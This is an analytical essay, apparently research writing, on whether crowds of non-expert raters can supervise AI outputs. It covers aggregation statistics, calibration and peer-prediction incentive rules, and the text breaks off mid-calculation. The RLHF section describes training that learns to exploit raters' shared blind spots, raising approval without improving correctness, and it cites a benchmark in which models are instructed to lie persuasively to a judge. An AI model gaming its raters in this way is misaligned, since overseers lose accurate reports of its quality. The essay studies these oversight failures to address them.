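# Non-expert crowds as judges of AI outputs: what peer grading and incentive design show

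## The problem of judging AI work that raters cannot check

In crowd evaluation of AI, many people, most of them without specialist training, judge an AI system's output, and a statistical rule combines their judgements into a single verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare and train models. The practice assumes that raters can tell good work from bad by looking at it. That assumption is reasonable for a recipe or a holiday plan, but it fails for much of the software, legal analysis and mathematics that AI systems now write. It is an open question whether many weak judgements, gathered under rules that reward care and honesty, can still provide enough information to supervise those systems.

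The mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is an extreme case of this problem. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But a long technical paper can take years to review, as Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, points out in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A senior colleague of hers found one of his favourite problems in the release and could not make sense of the claimed solution.

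Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory; seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

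A formal verification is a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate. Lee gives the number as 300, which is 42% of the manuscripts but about 80% of the families, so it is unclear what the percentage counts. A certificate establishes only that the code proves the statement written in the code, so people still have to check that this statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues note that nobody had confirmed this four days after the release. A similar mismatch affected a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion that OpenAI had published in September. A Cambridge team later showed that its Lean version does not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach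 to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code contains a valid but different solution.

Each of these proofs has a ground truth, a correct verdict that exists whether or not anyone can find it. Mathematics is a favourable field because a machine can do part of the checking. A legal opinion or a plan for a medical trial has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so readers' judgement is often the only check available.

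### Ratings as measurement and as training signal

Suppose raters judge a batch of 100 AI answers, of which 70 are correct. Each rater marks every answer "correct" or "incorrect" and is right 80% of the time, whether the answer is correct or not. On average, a rater approves 56 of the 70 correct answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. About 90% of the 62 approved answers are correct, compared with 70% of the full batch, but the 38 rejected answers include 14 correct ones.

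Such errors do little harm to the measurement of a model if the evaluator knows how often they occur. If a share *q* of the answers is correct, raters approve a share of 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.6*q*. An evaluator who sees 62% approval can solve for *q* and find that 70% of the answers are correct.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a rater, though. A rater who presses "correct" every time without reading anything is right 70% of the time in this batch, only ten points below the one who does the work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes the same point about a judge who believes whatever an AI tells it. Because current models mostly give true answers, such a judge would score very well while providing no oversight.

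Rating errors become dangerous in training. Most chatbot developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters prefer. In the standard version, raters see two outputs, A and B, for the same request and choose the better one. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, which assigns each output a number *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its outputs get a higher *r*, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model predicts what raters will like, so the correctness of an answer affects this procedure only through the raters' choices.

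If raters err at random, training cannot exploit their errors, because no feature of a wrong answer makes approval more likely. Real raters tend to err in patterns. They may trust a confident tone, a long derivation or a list of references, and a training process that tries millions of outputs will find such patterns even if nobody intends it to. Suppose that training leaves the number of correct answers in the batch above at 70 but changes the style of the wrong ones, so that raters approve 18 of the 30 instead of 6. Approval rises from 62% to 74%. The evaluator, still assuming that raters are right 80% of the time, solves for *q* again and gets 90%, an apparent gain of twenty points although the model has not improved. Meanwhile, the raters' accuracy has dropped to 68%, below the 70% that someone would achieve by approving everything unread. These figures are invented, but the problem is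 general. An error rate measured before training describes the untrained model's outputs, and it no longer applies once training has shifted those outputs toward errors that raters miss.

Sudhir and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a rating procedure rewards truth over persuasion. They compare the probability a judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it with the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that instead. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the AI's incentive to tell the truth. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the incentive is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. An incentive of zero would mean that the AI gains as much by lying. In a trial on 100 school-level arithmetic problems, they tested a procedure modelled on RLHF,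 in which the judge hears one argument and then states a probability. It gave truth no more advantage than rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already believed. This is thin evidence about people, because the judge was a small language model (GPT-4o mini) and the models that lied were instructed to. But the result fits the argument above, and the procedure that did better was a debate between two AIs, which gave the judge an opposing argument to weigh against a persuasive falsehood.

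### Scalable oversight, and what a crowd might add

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose outputs their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. It includes training methods that would make honesty the model's best strategy, and checks that catch false or harmful outputs once the model is in use. Debate is the best-known proposal. Others have a model criticise its own output, or break a hard question into parts small enough for a person to judge. Most of these methods are meant to help a single judge evaluate better.

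Experts could judge this work instead, but there are too few of them. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao gave this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon solve Olympiad problems under competition conditions. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said of the long proofs involved, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). His doubt proved wrong within weeks, when an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The shortage of graders has evidently not slowed AI systems, but it remains a problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs mathematics benchmarks, still describes checking proofs in ordinary language as "extremely labor intensive", and OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish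 without expert review.

A hundred raters can cover more outputs than one specialist, or judge the same output a hundred times. If they make different mistakes, the mistakes may cancel, and an output that fools one rater may not fool another with a different background. Developers can also use disagreement among raters to decide which items deserve an expert's time. No rater has to be an expert, meaning someone who could have produced the work or fully checked it. The raters don't have to be human either, since a language model can also report a judgement and costs far less. But the mistakes may not differ when the work is far beyond the raters. Laypeople shown a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, one of the items in OpenAI's release, would have very little to go on except how it looks, so they might all make the same mistake.

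Teachers faced a milder form of the shortage long before AI developers did. In an online course with 10,000 students and six staff, marking one assignment at fifteen minutes an essay would take 2,500 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for all six. With peer grading, the students do the marking. Each student marks perhaps five essays against a list of criteria, so every essay gets about five marks, which the course combines into a grade, often by taking the median. Staff also mark a sample to check how reliable the students' marks are.

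Peer grading closely resembles AI evaluation, since both involve too much work to mark, few trusted markers and many untrained ones, some of whom are reluctant. It is also very useful as evidence because an instructor can grade any single essay, which lets researchers compare the crowd's grade with a trusted one. But students have just attempted the assignment they are marking, so they are better placed to judge it than someone rating a proof or program they could never have written. Success in the classroom is therefore only a hopeful sign for AI evaluation, though failure there would be rather discouraging.

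### Three ways to be wrong

Raters can reach 80% accuracy in quite different ways. In one crowd, every rater reads carefully but misjudges one answer in five, and different raters misjudge different answers. Aggregation, which combines many ratings of one item into a single verdict, reduces this kind of random error. When one rater errs, most of the others do not, so a majority vote is right more often than any single rater.

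In another crowd, three quarters of the raters work hard and are right 90% of the time, while the rest guess at random. The average is again 80%, but here the problem is a lack of effort. Dishonesty, such as a student marking down a rival, looks much the same from outside. Adding raters dilutes the random guesses but costs more money. It is cheaper to reward careful reports, either through payment rules that compare raters with one another or through spot checks that compare some of a rater's reports with trusted verdicts.

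Suppose every rater in a crowd is honest and works hard, but they all misjudge the same 20 answers out of 100, rejecting 14 correct ones that look odd and accepting 6 wrong ones that look fine. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and so is the majority of a thousand such raters, because they all vote the same way. Adding more of these raters does not reduce the shared error, and neither does paying for honesty, since they already report what they believe. Correcting it requires outside information, such as an expert's verdict, a tool that checks part of the work, an argument that exposes the flaw, or raters who learned what they know from different sources.

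Raters who stop trying are more likely to approve everything or favour the longer answer than to choose at random, and if enough of them do so, they make the same errors. Training on ratings has a similar effect, because it rewards a model for finding whatever misleads most raters at once. Shared error is therefore the most important cause of bad ratings for AI supervision, and the one crowd methods are least able to correct.

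### Making honesty pay

Economists call a rule incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, honest and careful behaviour is in each person's own interest. For example, when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, even a greedy cutter will cut evenly, because the other child would take any larger piece. The rule works without either child trusting the other, but it assumes that both want the larger piece. If the cutter knows that the other child cannot resist icing, the cutter does better to cut a small piece with all the icing on it and keep the rest.

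In a crowd, the strategy that earns one rater the most may depend on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no one gains by deviating alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, as driving on the right is in France, because a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash. There can be more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be bad. Suppose raters earn a bonus whenever two of them give the same verdict. If all the others judge carefully, a rater may well do best by judging carefully too. If all the others press "correct" every time, a rater does best by doing the same, and the raters collect every bonus while their reports contain no information about the answers. This is called an uninformative equilibrium. A proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium therefore shows that a rater does best by being honest when the others are honest,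 but not that raters will reach that equilibrium or stay in it.

### Right answers and matters of taste

All of this assumes that a rating can be wrong, as it can for a proof, a diagnosis or a claim about the law. People's responses are the standard for whether a poem is moving or a reply is too chatty, so a rater who sincerely dislikes the poem has made no mistake. In such cases a crowd is a sample of opinion, and the difficulties are whom to ask and how to weigh those who disagree. Whether a crowd can supervise AI is mainly a question about work that has a right answer, and most of what follows is about such work.

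Actual ratings often mix the quality of the writing with the correctness of the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts in OpenAI's release as "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that those he had looked at cited other authors better, according to Infobae. Both were judging the writing, and a badly written proof may be correct. A rater who cannot follow the mathematics can judge only the writing, and will be tempted to treat its quality as a sign of whether the proof is correct.

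## Theory: when combining many weak judgements gives a right answer

A majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785 in what statisticians now call the jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number *n* of raters each judge whether an answer is correct, that each is right with probability *p*, and that they err independently, so that one rater's mistake gives no clue to whether another will make it. The majority is right when more than half of the raters are, which has probability

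Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* raters out of *n*. With *p* = 0.6, three raters give a correct majority 65% of the time, eleven raters 75% and 101 raters 98%. The promise of the theorem, as *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes it, is near-perfect accuracy from fallible laypeople, provided there are enough of them.

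The same formula gives a much worse result when *p* is below one half. If each rater is right 40% of the time, 101 raters produce a correct majority only about 2% of the time. Voting among many raters turns a slight tendency toward right or wrong judgements into a near certainty. Raters who trust a confident tone will be right less than half the time when they judge wrong answers that sound confident.

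### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters usually do better on some items than on others. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the answers are wrong but look right. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of 101 raters gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong, so it scores about 75%. It would score about 98% if the raters were right 60% of the time on every item.

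Statisticians measure this with the correlation *r* between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. (In the example just given it is 0.125.) If each vote has variance σ² and every pair of raters has correlation *r*, the average of *n* votes has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the crowd:

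*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At a correlation of *r* = 0.1, 101 raters count as 101/11, or about nine, independent raters. Nine such raters, each right 60% of the time, produce a correct majority 73% of the time. The formula gives the spread of the votes exactly but the accuracy of the majority only roughly, because accuracy also depends on how the correlation arises. Hiring 900 more raters raises the effective size from 9.2 to 9.9, and no number of raters can raise it above 1/*r*, which is ten. Keeping the original 101 raters but halving the correlation raises it to almost 17. An evaluator with money to spend should therefore look for raters who think differently before looking for more raters.

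Letting raters see each other's answers can create correlation. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites experiments by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who saw others' estimates gave more similar ones, which can make the crowd less accurate. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping raters apart, but that doesn't help when raters learned the same wrong rule at school.

### Estimating who is reliable

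A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. If raters' errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With these weights, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. But the evaluator needs to know each rater's accuracy to set the weights, and estimating it seems to require the correct verdicts, which the evaluator lacks.

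Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way round this in 1979, and it is still a standard method. Their model gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible correct verdict. For a yes-or-no judgement that means two numbers: how often the rater approves correct answers, and how often the rater approves wrong ones. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, set out the procedure, which amounts to this:

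1. Make a first guess at the verdict on every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those verdicts as true and calculate each rater's error rates, along with the share of items that are correct.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each item is correct, giving reliable raters more influence.
4. Go back to step 2, now counting each item according to its probability, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

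A rater who approves everything soon loses all influence, because they are as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one.

A simplified version with yes-or-no verdicts shows why this works. Suppose five raters independently judge a very large batch. Two of them are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The majority is right on 88% of the items. Comparing each rater with the majority gives estimated accuracies of 86% for the strong pair and 68% for the other three. These estimates are inaccurate, but they still give the strong pair a combined weight of 3.6 against 2.3 for the other three, so the pair prevails whenever they agree. The weighted vote is right on 93% of the items, and comparing each rater with it gives new estimates of 91% and 63%, close to the true accuracies.

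The method also helps with real raters. Ibrahim and colleagues report results on three sets of judgements from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Compared with a majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method cut the error rate from 35% to 30% on judging whether texts were relevant to a search, from 21% to 12% on identifying birds, and from 10% to 7% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A poorly chosen method can give much worse results, though. One that gives each rater a single accuracy figure, and is designed for data in which every rater has judged every item, was wrong on 49% of the sentence pairs, hardly better than guessing.

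### Why agreement cannot expose a shared error

All of these gains come from treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose we replace the strong pair in the example with two raters who judge proofs by appearance. These two always give the same verdict and are right 60% of the time, while the other three work independently and are each right 70% of the time. The majority verdict is initially right 72% of the time. Because the pair always vote together, they side with the majority more often than the others do, and the first comparison puts their accuracy at 85%, against 69% for the independent three. With weights based on these estimates, the pair decide every item. Accuracy drops to 60%, but the next comparison rates the pair at 100% and the three better raters at 54%, which looks like strong evidence that the new verdicts are right.

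The model excludes this case by assuming that raters' reports are independent of one another once the correct verdict on an item is fixed. Given enough items, the reports of three raters are then enough to recover each rater's error rates, except for one ambiguity. A crowd that is right 80% of the time produces the same reports as a crowd that is wrong 80% of the time on a batch with all the correct verdicts reversed. Analysts resolve this ambiguity by assuming that raters do better than chance, which is uncertain when the error is subtle and the work is far beyond the raters' ability.

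Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to find raters whose reports are unusually correlated and treat them as one source of information. This improved accuracy in an experiment with simulated raters. It would help with the pair who judge by appearance, because there are three independent raters to compare them with.

Combining judgements cannot help when most of the crowd shares the error. In one crowd of 100 raters, 70 competent ones might reject a flawed proof while 30 careless ones accept it. In another, 70 might reject a sound proof because its notation looks strange, while the 30 who understand it accept it. If each crowd splits the same way on a whole batch of similar proofs, the two sets of reports are identical. Any rule that uses only the reports must then return the same verdicts for both crowds, so it will be wrong about one of them, however many proofs of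 the same kind they judge.

### Whether to trust an aggregator's confidence

An evaluator could tolerate some wrong verdicts if the aggregator's confidence showed which ones to doubt. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the verdicts are right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked calibration on 39 sets of human judgements with known answers. They found that the common methods are badly calibrated, with majority voting underconfident and Dawid-Skene and similar models overconfident.

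Majority voting has this fault because people read the share of votes as a probability. With 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the winning side typically gets about 60 votes, yet it is right 98% of the time. Singer and colleagues prove that as a crowd of independent raters grows, the vote share becomes calibrated only if the raters' average accuracy approaches 100%. They also prove that a rule using independent raters' true error rates would be perfectly calibrated. Dawid-Skene has to estimate those rates, and it treats each rater's report as independent evidence. Its overconfidence on real data therefore suggests bad estimates, raters who err together, or both. Because the theory covers only independent raters, we cannot use it to tell how much each contributes.

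Singer and colleagues sorted verdicts by the confidence assigned to them and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. Across all the datasets, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid-Skene. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more ratings per item, the gap for Dawid-Skene fell to 5.4 points, while the gap for majority voting was 12.3. Dawid-Skene has to estimate error rates, and having more data evidently helps it do so.

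The correction they tested is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. This reduced the average gap for Dawid-Skene from 13.6 to 5.9 points. It did little for majority voting alone, but mixing in the output of Dawid-Skene before scaling reduced the gap to 8.5 points. To choose *T*, and so to learn how far to believe the crowd, an evaluator needs some items whose correct verdicts are known. A value of *T* fitted to one model's outputs may also not suit the next model's.

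### Asking raters what others will say

Raters often know something about how other people will vote, but an ordinary ballot doesn't collect that information. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

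The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore very high. The actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, so "no" wins despite being in the minority.

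Prelec and colleagues show that asking people how sure they are and giving more weight to confident votes can fail even when everyone reasons ideally. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. In their model, everyone knows how likely each answer was at the outset and what share of people would vote "yes" if the statement were true and if it were false. Each person then treats their own vote as evidence and uses the laws of probability to work out how confident to be. The figures below follow from the numbers Prelec and colleagues chose.

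| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of a "yes" voter | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of a "no" voter | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Votes and confidence are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only those two measures can get both right. The predictions differ between the questions, and they indicate the right answer to each.

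In a limited sense, this rule gets around the impossibility in the previous example, because it uses information that votes do not contain. But it requires strong assumptions. Respondents must share the same background beliefs and have a good idea of how people would vote in each case. An answer must also attract more votes when it is true than when it is false. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under such conditions and with enough respondents, the rule selects the best answer the available evidence supports. That answer will still be wrong if the evidence misleads everyone. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) argues that the guarantee covers only a narrow range of the ways information can be spread among people, and proposes another rule that uses beliefs about others' beliefs.

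A mistaken minority can also make the rule fail. Suppose 85% of raters correctly accept a proof and expect 95% to do so. The other 15% wrongly believe they have found a subtle flaw that most people will miss, and expect 80% to accept the proof. The average prediction is about 93%, but only 85% accept, so the rule rejects a sound proof. These numbers are invented, but it is not rare for people to wrongly believe they have noticed something others missed.

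Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks judged by professionals and laypeople. Compared with majority voting, the rule made 21% fewer errors overall and 48% fewer on the capitals. On the 290 items for which they had measured confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

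The art prices show the kind of shared error that the surprisingly popular rule can correct. Both groups knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, an average professional put the price above $30,000 in 30% of cases, but the professionals' majority vote did so in only 10%. Each rater had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and the vote counted that same allowance once per rater. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

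The rule was weakest on general knowledge questions, where it made only 14% fewer errors than majority voting. On 81% of those questions, people predicted a vote between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. They had no clear idea of what others would say, so their predictions gave the rule little information. This was also the only study to recruit from Mechanical Turk, where developers might look for raters of AI outputs. Those raters would have the same difficulty predicting how others would judge an unfamiliar proof or legal argument, and the rule needs at least some of them to see the flaw and realise that others won't.

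A rater who wants a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting too few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Another response to shared error is to recruit people who know different things and ask each only about what they know. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but quite sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements like this, which only rule answers out.

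Their method applies to questions with *K* possible answers, each in one specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

Let *A* be the AI system's accuracy, and *q* the share of questions on which its answer differs from the one ruled out. When the system is right, its answer always differs. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, so its answer differs with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore *q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), and solving for *A* gives

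*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose specialists rule out one of four answers on each of 300 questions, and the system avoids the excluded answer on 270 of them. Then *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, without anyone having to know the correct answer to any question.

Negative judgements carry less information, so the evaluator needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many to match the precision of ordinary answers. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times if there are 16 possible answers and the system is right 20% of the time. The accuracy estimate also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the exclusions in the example had wrongly ruled out the correct answer, *q* would fall to 0.87 and the estimate to 61%. Specialists also should not choose which answers to exclude, because they would tend to pick obviously wrong ones that the system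 would also have avoided, which would make its accuracy look too high.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the full set was 78.0%. Three runs using 300 negative judgements averaged 77.0% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining ordinary answers with a larger number of negative ones, each weighted by its precision, gave 78.0% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On GPQA, a smaller set of graduate-level science questions, the combined estimate was 65.1%, compared with 59.5% on the full set. On a Japanese task of sorting financial reports into 16 industries, where the model was right about a fifth of the time, negative judgements alone gave very imprecise estimates, as the formula predicts.

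No specialists took part. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often a real cardiologist would be wrong in ruling out a heart problem. Specialists who share a blind spot would still mislead the evaluator.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide software that designs and improves arrangements of language-model calls. The resulting systems beat the hand-made designs on three benchmarks. This evidence is weakened because they ran the search with both the raw share *q* and the corrected accuracy, then reported whichever did better. One of the two search programs reached 47% on GPQA with the raw share and 42% with the correction. The correction is a straight-line function of *q*, so it ranks candidate systems in the same order. The five-point gap therefore suggests that the search is noisy or sensitive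 to the scale of its scores.

Ruling out one option helps to measure a system's overall accuracy, but it seldom settles whether a particular answer is right, because specialists would have to rule out all the alternatives. Most AI outputs are also not choices among fixed options. Yin and colleagues suggest recasting some open-ended work in that form. For example, when software fails, each engineer can rule out the component they maintain. A long proof is harder to divide, because the mistake may lie in how two parts fit together, and specialists who have each cleared their own part can all miss it.

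## Theory: paying for honest reports when the right answer is unknown

Statistical rules for combining judgements take the raters' reports as given. But reading a long proof takes hours, and a rater who gets the same fee for every report earns the most per hour by pressing a button without reading anything. An evaluator who knew the right answers could pay for accuracy, but when nobody knows them, the payment has to depend on the reports themselves. Economists and computer scientists have developed a family of such payment rules, called peer prediction, which score each rater's report by its statistical relation to other raters' reports.

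### Scoring a forecast against an outcome

These rules build on an older idea for paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster states a probability *q* of rain tomorrow. Paying *q* dollars if it rains and 1 − *q* dollars if it stays dry rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to earn 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, dollars, and so does best by claiming that rain is certain.

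A proper scoring rule is a payment that is highest on average when forecasters state what they really believe. The logarithmic rule pays ln *q* if it rains and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* expects

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a probability is negative, but the payer can add a fixed sum, or multiply every score by the same positive number, without changing which forecast is best.

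A drawback of the logarithmic rule is its unlimited losses. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that then happens scores −4.6, and lower probabilities score even worse. The quadratic rule keeps every score between −1 and 1. The score is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

An evaluator could use either rule to pay raters for stating the probability that an AI answer is correct, as long as the evaluator eventually learns whether it is. Neither rule works for a proof that nobody will check, because there is no outcome to score the stated probability against.

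### Using another rater's report as the outcome

The simplest substitute for a known right answer is output agreement, which pays two raters when they give the same verdict on the same item. It is popular and easy to explain, but *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2016) points out that it does not generally reward honesty.

In the batch of 100 AI answers, 70 are correct, and each rater is right 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At a dollar per match, each earns an average of 68 cents per item. If both say "correct" every time, they always agree and each earns a dollar per item, so the uninformative equilibrium pays better than honesty.

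Output agreement also fails when errors are rare, even if everyone else is honest. Suppose that 90 of the 100 answers are correct. A rater says "incorrect" on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the items, and two raters both say it on 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 10%. A rater who finds an apparent mistake therefore has a 0.10/0.26 = 38% chance of matching another rater by reporting it, and a 62% chance by saying "correct". As an AI model improves and its mistakes become rarer, output agreement increasingly pays raters not to report the mistakes they find.

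*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this second problem by combining peer comparison with a proper scoring rule. The rater reports only a verdict. The evaluator uses it to forecast the report of another rater, the reference rater, and scores that forecast against the reference rater's actual report.

In the batch with 90 correct answers, both raters say "correct" on 58% of the items, both say "incorrect" on 10%, and they disagree on the remaining 32%. A verdict of "correct" therefore implies that the reference rater will say "correct" with probability 0.58/0.74, or 78%. A verdict of "incorrect" implies a probability of 0.16/0.26, or 62%. The logarithmic rule turns these forecasts into payments:

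| Rater's report | Implied chance that the reference rater says "correct" | Score if the reference rater says "correct" | Score if the reference rater says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 78% | −0.24 | −1.53 |
| "Incorrect" | 62% | −0.49 | −0.96 |

A rater who has found a mistake believes the chance is 62%. Reporting the mistake scores 0.62 × (−0.49) + 0.38 × (−0.96), or −0.67 on average. Saying "correct" scores −0.74, because it commits the rater to a 78% forecast they do not believe. A rater who thinks the answer is correct also does better by saying so, scoring −0.52 instead of −0.59. Raters do not have to do this arithmetic, but they have to trust the evaluator to do it properly.

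The rule works only if a rater's own verdict changes what they should expect others to say, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. The rule can also motivate effort. In this batch, a careful rater scores −0.56 on average, while a rater who says "correct" without reading scores −0.58. The gap is small, so the evaluator has to multiply all the scores by a number large enough that the extra pay outweighs the effort of reading. Adding a fixed sum to each payment keeps raters from losing money.

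To fill in the table, however, the evaluator must already know what share of the answers is correct and how often raters err, which is what an evaluator of a new AI system is trying to find out. The raters must also hold the same beliefs. Even then, the rule leaves the uninformative equilibrium in place. If everyone says "correct" every time, each report scores −0.24, compared with an average of −0.56 for honest reports. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), later work modified the rule so that honest reporting pays more than any other equilibrium, but the evaluator still needs full knowledge of the raters' shared beliefs.

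*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do without that knowledge. An evaluator can give each rater several similar items and learn from the pattern of reports, or ask raters what they expect others to say.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Raters who say "correct" every time agree about the same item, but they also agree about different items. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this to tell blind agreement from informed agreement. In its smallest version, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe with two raters and three items, the procedure is as follows:

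1. Both raters judge item A. One of them also judges item B, and the other judges item C.
2. Each rater gains 1 if their verdicts on A match.
3. Each rater loses 1 if the verdict on B matches the verdict on C.

The raters do not know which of their items will serve which purpose. In the batch with 70 correct answers, the calculation for two honest raters is:

- Both approve A with probability 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.46.
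- Both reject A with probability 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22.
- They therefore match on A with probability 0.46 + 0.22 = 0.68.
- Each approves a randomly chosen item with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and rejects it with probability 0.38.
- The verdicts on B and C concern unrelated items, so they match with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.3844 + 0.1444, or about 0.529.
- The average payment is 0.68 − 0.529 = 0.151.
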